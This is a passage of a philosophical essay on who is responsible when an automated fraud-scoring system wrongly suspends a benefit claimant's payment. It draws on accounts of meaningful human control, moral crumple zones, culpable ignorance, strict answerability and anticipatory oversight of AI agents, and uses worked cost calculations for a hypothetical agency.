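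The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven considered the whole system. Their theory of "meaningful human control", which they developed for autonomous weapons, has two conditions. Under the *tracking condition*, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under the *tracing condition*, at least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

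To meet the tracing condition, the same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The agency would have the same problem if the developer knew that the model does badly on seasonal workers but the officer, who expects to take the blame, did not.

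However, the agency could also meet the tracing condition through a well-informed manager, even if the officers understood nothing. The condition can establish that somebody is answerable for the system, but not that a particular sign-off made an officer responsible. That depends on the officer's own position.

### What the officers in versions B and C can do

In version B, the officer has the power to keep a payment going but not enough time to review every case properly. At thirty minutes a file, she can properly review sixteen of the day's 240 cases. If she picks them at random, she will find on average 0.8 of the twelve wrong recommendations.

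The officer could do much better if her manager told her that about fifteen of the day's cases concern seasonal workers and that about nine of those recommendations are wrong. She could then spend seven and a half hours on those fifteen files and find nine of the twelve mistakes, although this would leave her half an hour for the other 225 cases. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that can help an overseer. How much the officer is responsible for therefore depends partly on what other people chose to find out and pass on.

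Version C meets the conditions much better. An officer is plainly to blame if she sees payslips in the file that explain Ana's irregular income and approves the suspension anyway, but not if she reads the file carefully and the payslips are missing because of a fault in the agency's scanner.

Still, version C can fail even if nobody changes the time limit. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfair hiring while inviting only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when she can remedy unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. An officer would face a similar conflict if her manager also gave her a target for money saved from fraud, since every refusal would take her further from that target.

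Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### Blame for a decision that is not one's own

Even if the officers in version C have everything they need, they start from a recommendation that depends on weightings and a threshold that other people chose. Zeiser raises this problem through the example of Susan, a recruiter who follows an AI tool's ranking.

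Susan wants gender balance and diversity but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If she read all the applications herself, these values would make the choice hers. When she follows the ranking without understanding what decided it, other values replace them. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*, which occurs when a person uses a tool that presupposes certain values, those values significantly influence the outcome, and the person has not endorsed them.

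This can happen even if the tool makes no mistake, since it could get every fact about every applicant right and still give work experience more weight than Susan would. Susan can still be to blame for negligence despite the gap. An officer who approves Ana's suspension based on a score is in the same position.

Walton (2026) takes the point further in *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. He runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. He imagines a firm that trains a system on its old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter can override any ranking, but she never examines what the firm means by a high performer. Walton argues that she has control over the decision, yet nobody has really judged whom the firm should hire and on what grounds. "Nobody" seems too strong, because someone at the firm chose the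 label and the records, though perhaps without much thought. But the recruiter's power to override did not lead her to ask about either.

Zeiser distinguishes *prescriptive* systems, which recommend an action, from *descriptive* systems, which only supply information. One prescriptive system uses doctors' past decisions to estimate the probabilities that they would choose particular treatments for a given breast cancer patient, and its users can read these probabilities as recommendations. A descriptive system might classify a mole as potentially cancerous. Someone still has to decide whether to remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone, so more of the decision is theirs.

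Descriptive systems also involve value judgements, because their developers decide what to measure and how to collect and organise the data. Zeiser cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs did worst on women with darker skin, largely because of unrepresentative training data. A user of such a program unknowingly adopts its developers' carelessness. Zeiser therefore suggests that attributability may come in degrees.

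He considers three remedies. The first is to make the system's values clear enough for users to endorse or reject them. The second is to let users adjust the system to match their own values. The third is to use descriptive systems and leave the choice of action to people. This helps, but the information still has values built into it.

Adjusting the system might suit Susan, but it would be a bad idea in a benefits agency because Ana's income would then depend on which officer got her file. It would be fairer for the agency to set one threshold, publish its reasons and let officers object. The decision would then belong mostly to the agency, as it does when any official applies a rule someone else wrote. Zeiser allows for this, since he says whether a gap is a problem depends on how much individual judgement matters for the task. But officials can usually read the rules they apply, and they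 may not realise that a number in the software is such a rule.

### What a threshold of 0.8 assumes

The agency's threshold contains a value judgement that simple arithmetic can make explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant has committed fraud, C_FP the loss from suspending someone who was entitled to the payment (a false positive), and C_FN the loss from continuing to pay someone who was not (a false negative).

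If the agency suspends the payment, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the suspension is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If the agency keeps paying, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Suspending is the cheaper choice when *p* is above

*p*\* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With *p*\* = 0.8, this gives C_FP = 4 × C_FN. A manager who sets the threshold at 0.8 therefore acts as if a wrongful suspension were four times as bad as a missed fraud. At 0.5 the two would be equally bad, and the ratio would rise to nine to one at 0.9 and nineteen to one at 0.95.

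The calculation assumes that correct decisions cause no losses and that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that eight in ten claimants who score 0.8 have committed fraud. The manager may never have done this calculation. Perhaps she chose 0.8 because it produced a manageable number of cases. Even so, her choice determines how much weight Ana's six weeks without money are given.

Ana's case scored 0.93. An officer who thinks a wrongful suspension is nineteen times as bad as a missed fraud would suspend only at 0.95 or above. If the officer approves Ana's suspension because of the score, she is acting on a value judgement she rejects, and she could not tell this from her screen.

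The formula also gives reasons to criticise the agency by its own standards. Of the 300 seasonal workers in the month's recommendations, only 120, or 40%, have committed fraud, far below the threshold of 0.8. If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful suspension as four, suspending all 300 does 180 × 4 = 720 units of harm, whereas paying all 300 does 120. By the manager's own ratio, the agency should not suspend any seasonal worker on the score alone.

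The ratio also affects the choice between versions B and C. If a missed fraud costs £1,000, a wrongful suspension is equivalent to £4,000, and the 240 wrongful suspensions cost £960,000 a month. Reviewing every case properly would take 2,400 hours and cost £96,000 at £40 an hour. Even if the reviewers caught only a quarter of the wrongful suspensions, they would prevent £240,000 of harm, leaving aside any mistakes of their own. A manager who chose both the 0.8 threshold and version B would have trouble reconciling the two choices.

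### Whether a reviewer needs the model's reasons

Zeiser's first remedy requires that reviewers have a way to find out why a system made a recommendation. In 2022 Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued that without one, reviewers often cannot be responsible at all.

In their example, a hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, and the human resources manager, Herbert, follows the recommendation. The system is biased, but a trustworthy organisation has accredited it, so Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. He knows he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know he is discriminating against her, so on their view he is not responsible for discriminating. An explanation could have changed this by showing him that the recommendation depended heavily on April's university, hobbies and postcode. He might then have noticed that the university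 was a historically Black one and become suspicious.

They then imagine that Herbert, who has read the applications himself, puts April in his top three, while the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, such as people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Because he cannot tell which, his choice will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or not. When he and the system agree, the recommendation doesn't change what he does. So without an explanation, the system is either pointless or a threat to Herbert's responsibility.

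They argue that Herbert needs a *reason explanation*, which sets out the information that counted for or against April and how much weight it had. He could then tell whether he and the system disagree about a fact, such as how much experience she has, or about how much weight that fact should have. Other explanations are less helpful. Suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He cannot tell whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the credit for her degree, and he might agree with one and not the other.

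This argument sets too high a standard for a benefit claim. If an officer and the model disagree about Ana, the officer can phone Ana's employer to find out which is right, without knowing the model's reasons. Herbert cannot look up whether April will be a good manager, but even he could use the system's track record. If he knew the system had been right in eight of their last ten disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary.

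Baum and his co-authors could reply that a track record would not reveal that Herbert was discriminating against April. This seems right, and it suggests that reason explanations matter most when a decision is wrong because of its grounds. A reviewer can detect a wrongful suspension from the facts of the claim, since the suspension is wrong because the claimant was entitled to the money. But a rejection can be discriminatory even if the applicant was not the best one, so a reviewer who never sees the grounds may miss the discrimination.

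In practice, explanations can also mislead, because many methods replace the model with a simpler approximation. Zeiser cites a criticism of heat maps, which show a doctor the part of an image that most influenced a model but leave her to work out whether it should have. That takes time and expertise. If an agency gave the officer in version B a list of reasons but still only two minutes, the list would mainly make her easier to blame, because it would add to what she "should have known" without making it much easier for her to act on it.

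### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and, in practice, the people who designed it and manage it.

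One of Elish's main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and other valves were closed because someone had failed to reopen them after a test two days earlier.

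The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps, overriding a safety system that was working correctly. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

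Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but says that focusing on them hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators. Her close reading of a few accidents and how people responded to them shows that blame can fall on the nearest person in this way, but not how often it does.

It could easily happen at the agency. In version B, the officer's name, not the manager's, is on all 4,800 approvals. A journalist looking into Ana's case would find out who approved the suspension, and when, long before learning who decided that two minutes was enough.

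### Signing without being able to check

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who thought they understood what was happening in the reactor, the officer knows that she has not examined the files. She also knows that some of the people in them are entitled to their money and that her click will stop them from getting it. One could argue that she is at fault simply for signing off.

Her obvious defence is that she did not know Ana's case was one of the wrong ones, but this is much weaker if her ignorance is her own fault. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when ignorance is culpable. *Volitionists* hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware they had to inform themselves better. *Attributionists* hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern.

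Zimmerman, a volitionist, looks for earlier and earlier faults, which leaves very little blame. But if the officer was well aware that she should have checked the files, even volitionists can blame her without looking for an earlier fault.

The two views can disagree about which officer to blame. Suppose one officer in version B worries about the files she did not read, while another has never thought about them. Volitionists have grounds to blame the worried officer, because she knew she should check, and would excuse the other, who never realised she should. Attributionists would blame the indifferent officer, and may excuse the worried one if her ignorance is due more to pressure of work than to a lack of concern.

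It would be odd to blame the worried officer but not the indifferent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection: if blame required conscious awareness of wrongdoing, people could escape it just by avoiding the thought. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that accounts like the volitionists' rely on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes one based on a person's capacities. If blame depends on what the indifferent officer could have realised, she has little excuse, because anyone who clicks "approve" 240 times a day can work out that she is not checking much.

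The worried officer might reply that she suspected she was doing something wrong but did not *know* it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, there is a plausible argument that lacking this knowledge does not excuse someone who believes the act is wrong. The philosopher Gideon Rosen gives the example of Dorfman, who wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar instead. This time the chemist sells him real arsenic, and his wife dies. Dorfman did not know it was arsenic, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist, but he is no less to blame.

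The officer is not much like Dorfman. She does not want to harm anyone, and she correctly believes that each recommendation is probably right. But she may believe it is wrong to approve files she has not read. Doing so is a fault in how she does her job, even in the 228 cases a day where the recommendation is correct. If the form says "I have reviewed this case", she also makes a false statement each time.

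How much we should blame her depends on what else she could have done. Since payments continue until she approves a suspension, she could have approved only the suspensions she had time to review and left the other 224 cases alone. That would have protected nearly all the claimants entitled to their money, but the agency would have kept paying about 213 people a day who were not. Her manager would have noticed. If the worst she could expect was an unpleasant conversation, she should probably have left those cases alone anyway. If she would have lost her job, she has a much better excuse, although she could still have told the manager in writing that she could not check all the cases.

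Van den Hoven argues that before people start work, they have a duty to check that their working environment will let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone check it for them. A pilot who neglects this and later finds himself locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision may be responsible for the collision. Designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. The officer could hardly have learned about the two minutes from a job advertisement, but she would have known about them after a day at work.

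This is consistent with Elish's argument, because blaming the officer does not reduce the blame others deserve. Sterz and colleagues allow that an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, give the example of German hospitals, where the attending physician, the medical director and the hospital may all be responsible for one bad outcome. They think responsibility gaps arise when this shared responsibility is managed badly. In version B, the officer is to blame for signing files she had not read, and the manager is to blame for creating a job that nobody could do without signing unread files. The manager is usually more at fault, because she had more freedom to act differently and her choice affected every case.

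### Approving a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one

A reviewer can also make the mistake of overriding a correct recommendation, so that the agency keeps paying someone who has committed fraud. The 0.8 threshold is based on this mistake being a quarter as bad as approving a wrongful suspension.

For the officer herself, though, overriding a right recommendation may look worse than approving a wrong one. If she approves a wrong recommendation, the error began elsewhere and many people contributed to it, but if she overrides a right one, nothing would have gone wrong without her. Elish quotes a journalist who said in a 1999 documentary that the plant at Three Mile Island "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened. An override is also more fully the officer's own decision in Zeiser's sense, because she has set aside the system's weightings and relied on her own.

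But neither of these facts makes her more blameworthy. Her blame depends on whether she acted reasonably on the evidence she had, and the threshold implies how much evidence she needs. If suspension is justified only when the probability of fraud is at least 0.8, she should refuse to suspend whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the claimant is entitled to the money, even if she thinks the model is probably right. A supervisor who accepts an override only with proof of a mistake is holding her to a much stricter standard than the threshold implies.

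An officer who knows nothing about a case beyond the overall error rate should approve the recommendation, though. If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per case is 0.95 units from overriding and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units from approving. An agency therefore has some reason to ask officers to explain their overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain may also make officers more attentive. The requirement would also make it harder for someone like the racist in the admissions office to override recommendations out of prejudice.

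Requiring an explanation only for overrides can discourage reviewers from making them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may let a recommendation stand if they must file a report after overriding it and think they would have no good explanation to give. In version B, the effort alone could deter the officer. If the report takes ten minutes, she could review five other cases in that time, and reporting overrides of all twelve of the day's wrong recommendations would take two hours. She will be tempted to approve cases she has doubts about. Her manager may then cite the low number of overrides as evidence that the model is accurate.

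The rule also produces explanations for the wrong people. The agency would have written reasons when it let payments continue but not when it suspended them. Claimants whose payments continue have no reason to ask for an explanation. Ana does, but her file contains none because the officer could approve her suspension without giving one.

It would make more sense to require a reason for every suspension, whether or not a model recommended it. At 240 cases a day, officers would soon be pasting in the same sentence, so the agency would also have to give each officer fewer cases. The agency could also show reviewers the system's output only after they have made up their own minds, which Sterz and colleagues discuss as a way to protect independent judgement. An officer in version C could write down her view of the file before looking at the score. She would then have a reason on record whether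 she approved or overrode the recommendation, and her supervisor could ask about either decision.

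## Who answers when nobody reviewed the recommendation

In version A of the benefits agency, the model scores Ana's case 0.93, the software suspends her payment, and no officer opens her file. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that it is difficult to make a clear case against either the institution that replaced its decision-makers with a system or the system's developers, though it is tempting to hold one of them responsible.

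The case for holding someone responsible is clearer if it concerns the earlier decision to let suspensions take effect without review. Whoever made that decision had time to think, could find out the error rate and could have chosen differently.

### The decision to remove review

A firm can sometimes remove review without being negligent. Suppose a bank's model blocks card payments that look fraudulent, and 5% of the blocks are wrong. A wrong block does only £5 of harm, because the customer can release the payment by phone within minutes. The expected harm is therefore 25p a block. A five-minute review at £40 an hour would cost £3.33 and would also delay the payment, so the bank acts reasonably by skipping it.

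On the agency's figures, however, proper review at £96,000 a month pays for itself if officers catch 24 of the 240 mistakes, counting each wrongful suspension as £4,000 of harm, as before. A manager who chose version A to save that money would need some reason to think officers would catch fewer than one in ten.

She might reply that the agency used to run version B, where the officer approved everything, so Ana would have lost her payment either way. That may be true, and dropping an empty sign-off at least keeps officers from becoming moral crumple zones. But this shows only that version A is no worse than version B, and she had other choices.

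The agency could also take cheaper precautions than full review. Checking a random hundred suspensions each month, at thirty minutes a file, would cost £2,000. The agency would find about five mistakes, about four of them in the cases of seasonal workers, who make up only about six of the hundred. After a few months the pattern would be clear. The agency could then send all 300 seasonal workers' cases to an officer, who would see 180 of the 240 mistakes. This would take her 150 hours a month and cost £6,000.

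A manager who removed review may have acted reasonably if they tested the model, sampled its results, sent doubtful cases to an officer and corrected mistakes within days, even though some mistakes remain. A manager who removed review and took none of these precautions was negligent. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that only the negligent manager left a "control gap", their name for an unacceptable level of risk.

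Suppose the agency took every reasonable precaution and the system still wrongly suspended Ana's payment, for a reason no test could have revealed. Nobody was negligent, but she has still gone without money and may want someone to answer for it.

### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that someone does have to answer. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm. He calls this *strict moral answerability*. Like strict legal liability, it does not depend on fault, but the person owes an explanation and a response instead of a penalty.

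Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Like all drivers, he had a duty to guard against collisions, so he meets both conditions. Kiener thinks the child's parents can demand that the driver acknowledge his part in the accident, explain what happened and assure them that he had taken care. He owes them this even if they already know he was careful, because they may need to hear it from him.

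Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who has not taken his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener argues that the driver's reason to protect pedestrians also remains after the accident, so he must now do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, he would add an insult to the harm.

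The two cases differ in that the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took all the care he should have. Kiener responds that there was still a failure, since the driver's precautions did not achieve their purpose. It seems much worse for the driver to walk away from the parents than for a passer-by to do so, and Kiener's account explains why. This counts against a sceptic who says the driver owes only the sympathy any decent person would show. Kiener presents his account as the best explanation of such cases, not a proof.

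Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has no judgement to defend or revise. He adds that to be answerable, people must have had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did, and an unforeseeable accident gives them none. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that the relevant chance can come earlier. The driver could have checked his brakes before setting out. Likewise, although the agency's manager had no chance to respond to Ana's file, she had months to decide how the system would treat files like it.

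### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In their example, an agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group, drafting replies and declining meetings for dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, but if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, she would notice harm too late.

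They propose that she write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. This can reveal problems that no single action would show. For example, the agent may have a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns down may be students, who tend to ask at short notice.

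Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets and maintains such an agenda fulfills a moral duty by doing so. Roles bring duties to guard against harm, as drivers must guard against collisions and surgeons against harm to their patients. The agenda also comes from the person's roles, since it records what she owes to her students, colleagues and institution. When she runs an AI agent, they say, guarding against harm consists in setting, checking and revising its agenda, and that role requires nothing more of her.

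The last step is the hardest to accept. Baum and colleagues defend it by adding that perfunctory oversight does not count, and that if nobody can properly oversee a system, the duty is to put off using it. These additions make the claim plausible, but close to true by definition. The claim also covers only the duty to prevent harm. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, and the agency would still have to repay Ana.

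They then rely on the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people have to answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against before it. Ana can therefore ask whether the agency's rules adequately protected people entitled to payment, as the manager's role required. She need not show that the manager foresaw or controlled her particular suspension. The principle also applies to worse consequences, such as an eviction. If the benefit exists to pay people's rent, guarding against evictions is part of the manager's job, whether or not the manager thought of them.

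Baum and colleagues distinguish several ways in which oversight of this kind can fail. The table applies them to the agency.

| What went wrong | Example at the agency | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Specification failure*: the rules were incomplete or unsuitable | No rule sent seasonal workers' cases to an officer | The manager, who may be to blame |
| *Inspection failure*: nobody compared the results with the rules | Nobody sampled the suspensions | The manager, or the developer if the software kept no usable records |
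| *Translation failure*: the system could not take up a rule | The agency did not want irregular income alone to count as fraud, but the model could not apply that rule | The developer |
| *Compliance failure*: the system did not follow a rule in use | A fault suspended payments that scored 0.7 | The developer |
| No failure: the rules were reasonable and harm occurred anyway | Careful tests missed a rare kind of case | The manager, without blame |

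More than one row can apply to the same harm, and the manager and developer would then each be fully answerable.

One objection concerns moral luck, which arises when our moral judgement of a person depends on chance. Two equally careful managers might write identical rules in advance, and only one might meet a case that neither had imagined. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. They deny that it turns bad luck into fault, because a person has to answer either way, and if she could not reasonably have anticipated the case, her answer will excuse her. This is convincing if the people judging her can resist hindsight, but once Ana's case is known, a rule that would have covered it will look obvious.

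Another objection is that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that an organisation could produce them as "oversight theatre". They argue that their requirements make the pretence easier to detect, for instance because someone must compare the results with reasons and not just a checklist. They also point out that the person in charge remains answerable whatever the paperwork shows. One simple test is whether an inspection has ever led the agency to change a rule. If three years of monthly reports have changed nothing, probably nobody is using them.

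Much of this also applies to recommenders. "Suspend at 0.8 or above" is already a rule set in advance, though a crude one. The agency could add limits, such as never suspending more than half of a payment, and conditions for handing a case to an officer. It can also test new rules by running a frozen model on last year's cases, which makes testing easier for the agency than for the head of the research group.

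Other parts apply less well to the agency. A threshold cannot weigh a general consideration such as fairness to students in a case that no rule covers, as an agent might, so the agency has to turn each consideration into a precise rule or refer the case to a person. More importantly, Baum and colleagues turn to rules set in advance because reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of an agent, whereas an officer could review each of the agency's suspensions as a separate decision. The agency can therefore use their argument to show that it needs rules as well as review, but not that rules alone are enough. Their account of responsibility also covers only cases where a single person is in charge, and here an institution is.

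### Choosing among many people who could answer

If fault is unnecessary, many people may have to answer to Ana. Kiener illustrates this with a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, but those who contributed only a little still have one.

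For Ana, this could include the manager, the developer, and whoever chose the training data and connected the score to the payment system. Each would owe her an explanation of their part, and blame would follow only if the explanation revealed a fault. Kiener admits that making all of them answer is impractical, but that singling one out would be arbitrary and unjust.

Somebody could volunteer to take responsibility. David Enoch has argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, and that the lorry driver ought to do so. Kiener (2022) extended this to AI, arguing that people in a suitable position can take responsibility for the harm a system causes. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejected this harsher proposal and argued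 for taking on answerability instead.

In Kiener's later work, the volunteer is already strictly answerable before she declares anything, which meets the objection that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Her declaration only gives others permission to approach her first, so that singling her out is no longer unfair. Kiener's 2025 book, *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on the way states waive their immunity in international law. A state that waives its immunity allows someone to pursue a claim that already exists against it.

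At the agency, a director could announce before the launch that she will answer for every wrongful suspension. Ana would then know whom to write to, and the director would owe her an explanation and an apology. But the volunteer has to be someone who can change the system. If the agency pressured a junior officer to volunteer, it would create another moral crumple zone.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that no human may be blameworthy when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that the computing professionals who designed it must take responsibility anyway, because of a special connection between their agency and the system. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement and treats it as a kind of vicarious responsibility, in which one agent is responsible in some sense for what another does. For example, a parent might apologise and pay when her small child breaks a neighbour's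 window. She may have done nothing wrong, but it would be strange for her to say that the window was none of her business.

Goetze worries that developers will otherwise accept praise for their systems and refuse to put right the harm. On this view, the developer owes Ana an acknowledgement and some effort to make amends, even though it is not to blame. This seems incomplete for a recommender, because the developer may have sold the same model to another agency that uses it only to decide whom to write to. The people who decided what a score would lead to are more directly connected to Ana's suspension, and they may well be blameworthy.

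### The agency itself, and everyone else

Ana may not care which employee answers, because she dealt with the agency and the agency stopped her money. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, partly because its decisions can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to remove review only if the error rate is acceptable and the savings are large enough. The first thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks only the error rate is acceptable, and the third thinks only the savings are large enough. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the agency removes review, even though two of the three directors think it should not.

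In a case like this, it makes sense to say the agency made the decision. Pettit holds that an organisation can also deserve blame if it can understand what is at stake and act on that understanding. Porter and colleagues think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. Even on their view, there are practical reasons to start with the agency. It can repay Ana, correct her record and change the threshold, and it will still exist after the manager has moved to another job. Kiener's two conditions also seem to fit the agency, since it caused the suspension and had a duty to pay people who were entitled. It would then owe Ana an answer even if it was not at fault, and it could be to blame if it was. This does not excuse the directors, who knew how they were voting and could each have objected to the result.

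Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, spreads responsibility much more widely. She understands it as a practice of justifying one's actions to the people they affect. Following Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that all of us share responsibility for noticing problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that blaming individuals does too little to address structural injustice, because people can plead ignorance, hide behind their employer or point out how little power they have. Young extends responsibility to everyone whose actions help sustain the injustice and to those who benefit from it.

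This could include taxpayers who save money because the agency does without officers. They mostly owe Ana a fairer system in future, and blame has little to do with it. A fairer system would help the next seasonal worker, but it does not give Ana anyone to write to about her six weeks without money, so shared responsibility can only supplement the other answers.

Buddeberg warns that if nobody understands why a system reached a conclusion, people can at best explain why they used it. But for Kiener, an answer need not be a technical explanation. The agency could tell Ana why it used a model, why it chose 0.8, how often it knew the system would be wrong, and what it did about those errors. It could also tell her that she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues argue that she still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the model reached 0.93.

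### Whether answerability changes the subject

Matthias's gap concerned blame, which strict answerability leaves out. A critic can therefore say that Kiener leaves the gap open and only points out that someone is still answerable.

Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. The movements of the planets leave no gap, for example, because nobody thinks anyone should be responsible for them. He argues that if people reliably answered for the harm their systems cause, it is unclear why we would also need to blame them, unless their answers revealed a fault. He challenges those who believe there is a gap to say what else would be missing.

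Part of the objection still holds. In the terms used here, Kiener has shown that there need be no gap in answerability, which is not the same as accountability. Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability closes the gap "on its accountability dimension", but they mean only that someone owes an account. Blame also has other uses. It can express how serious a wrong was, and the prospect of it gives people a reason to be careful.

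But it is hard to find a case where the missing blame matters. If the manager was careless, she can be blamed for that. If she and everyone else were careful, blaming any of them would be unfair, even though Ana understandably wants someone to blame. In the remaining cases, everyone was slightly careless and their combined blame seems too small for the harm, but strict answerability cannot make up the difference.

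It does make fault easier to find. If the manager had to answer only when someone was at fault, Ana would have to prove that someone at the agency had been careless, using records she has never seen. If the manager has to answer regardless, the manager has to explain what precautions she took, so any carelessness is more likely to come out.

The lorry driver is also a misleading model for most of the agency's mistakes, because he hit one child by bad luck. An agency that wrongfully suspends about 240 people every month is more like a haulage company that knows how many pedestrians its lorries will hit next year. We would ask that company to justify running its lorries at all before we asked it to express regret. Strict answerability matters mainly for the few harms that remain after the agency has taken proper care.

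### Danaher's case for accepting some gaps

Danaher's defence of some responsibility gaps concerns tragic choices. He says people can cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that it was not really tragic, delegating it to someone else, or making it themselves and living with the psychological burden. Each approach has drawbacks, and delegating to another person only passes the burden on. A machine feels no such burden, so delegating to one could have fewer drawbacks, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible in the way a human decision-maker would have been.

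Ana's case is not of this kind, but suppose the agency also runs a hardship fund that can help 100 families, and 150 equally desperate families apply. An officer who turns away 50 of them may lie awake over it, however well she chooses, but nobody would have to lie awake over it if a model made the selection.

One reply is that the burden has moved to whoever decided how the model ranks families. That person may feel it less than the officer would, because she never sees the fifty names, but she has still decided what kind of family loses. If the 150 families are equally desperate, the agency could draw lots, which would spare the officer just as well without disguising the choice as a calculation. Danaher's argument is also a stronger case for freeing people from guilt than for freeing them from giving explanations. A family that the fund turned down can reasonably ask why there was money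 for only 100, and answering need not leave anyone with lasting guilt.

### The claim to a human decision

So far, only the 240 people whose suspensions were wrong have had grounds for complaint. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that people can have a complaint even when the decision was right. When a decision affects someone's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, she claims that leaving it to a machine can itself be an injustice, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

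Susienka's argument rests on what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as persons. When a judge sends someone to prison, or an insurer denies coverage for a life-saving treatment, she thinks someone who understands what this will do to the person's life should make the decision and communicate it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". In her view, an AI system cannot do it because it is not a moral agent and does not share human vulnerability. An employee who merely reports the system's output does not do it either. The claim is strongest where a role already creates duties to a particular person, as it does for doctors and judges.

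She adds that the people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because having to apply a rule to a particular person keeps open the question of whether the rule is good. An officer at the agency who met several seasonal workers might start to doubt how it treats irregular income, but version A has no such officer.

Some of Susienka's supporting claims go too far. She objects to statistical judgements because, she argues, we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But doctors rely on statistics when they recommend a treatment, and a patient would be foolish to ignore those statistics. Her better point is that nobody should consider statistics alone. It is also unclear how much recognition a human decision provides. The officer in version B is a moral agent, but she spends two minutes on Ana without giving her any thought. Susienka shares this doubt, since she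 expects people who can override a system to feel pressure not to. A right to a human decision would therefore have to be a right to something like version C.

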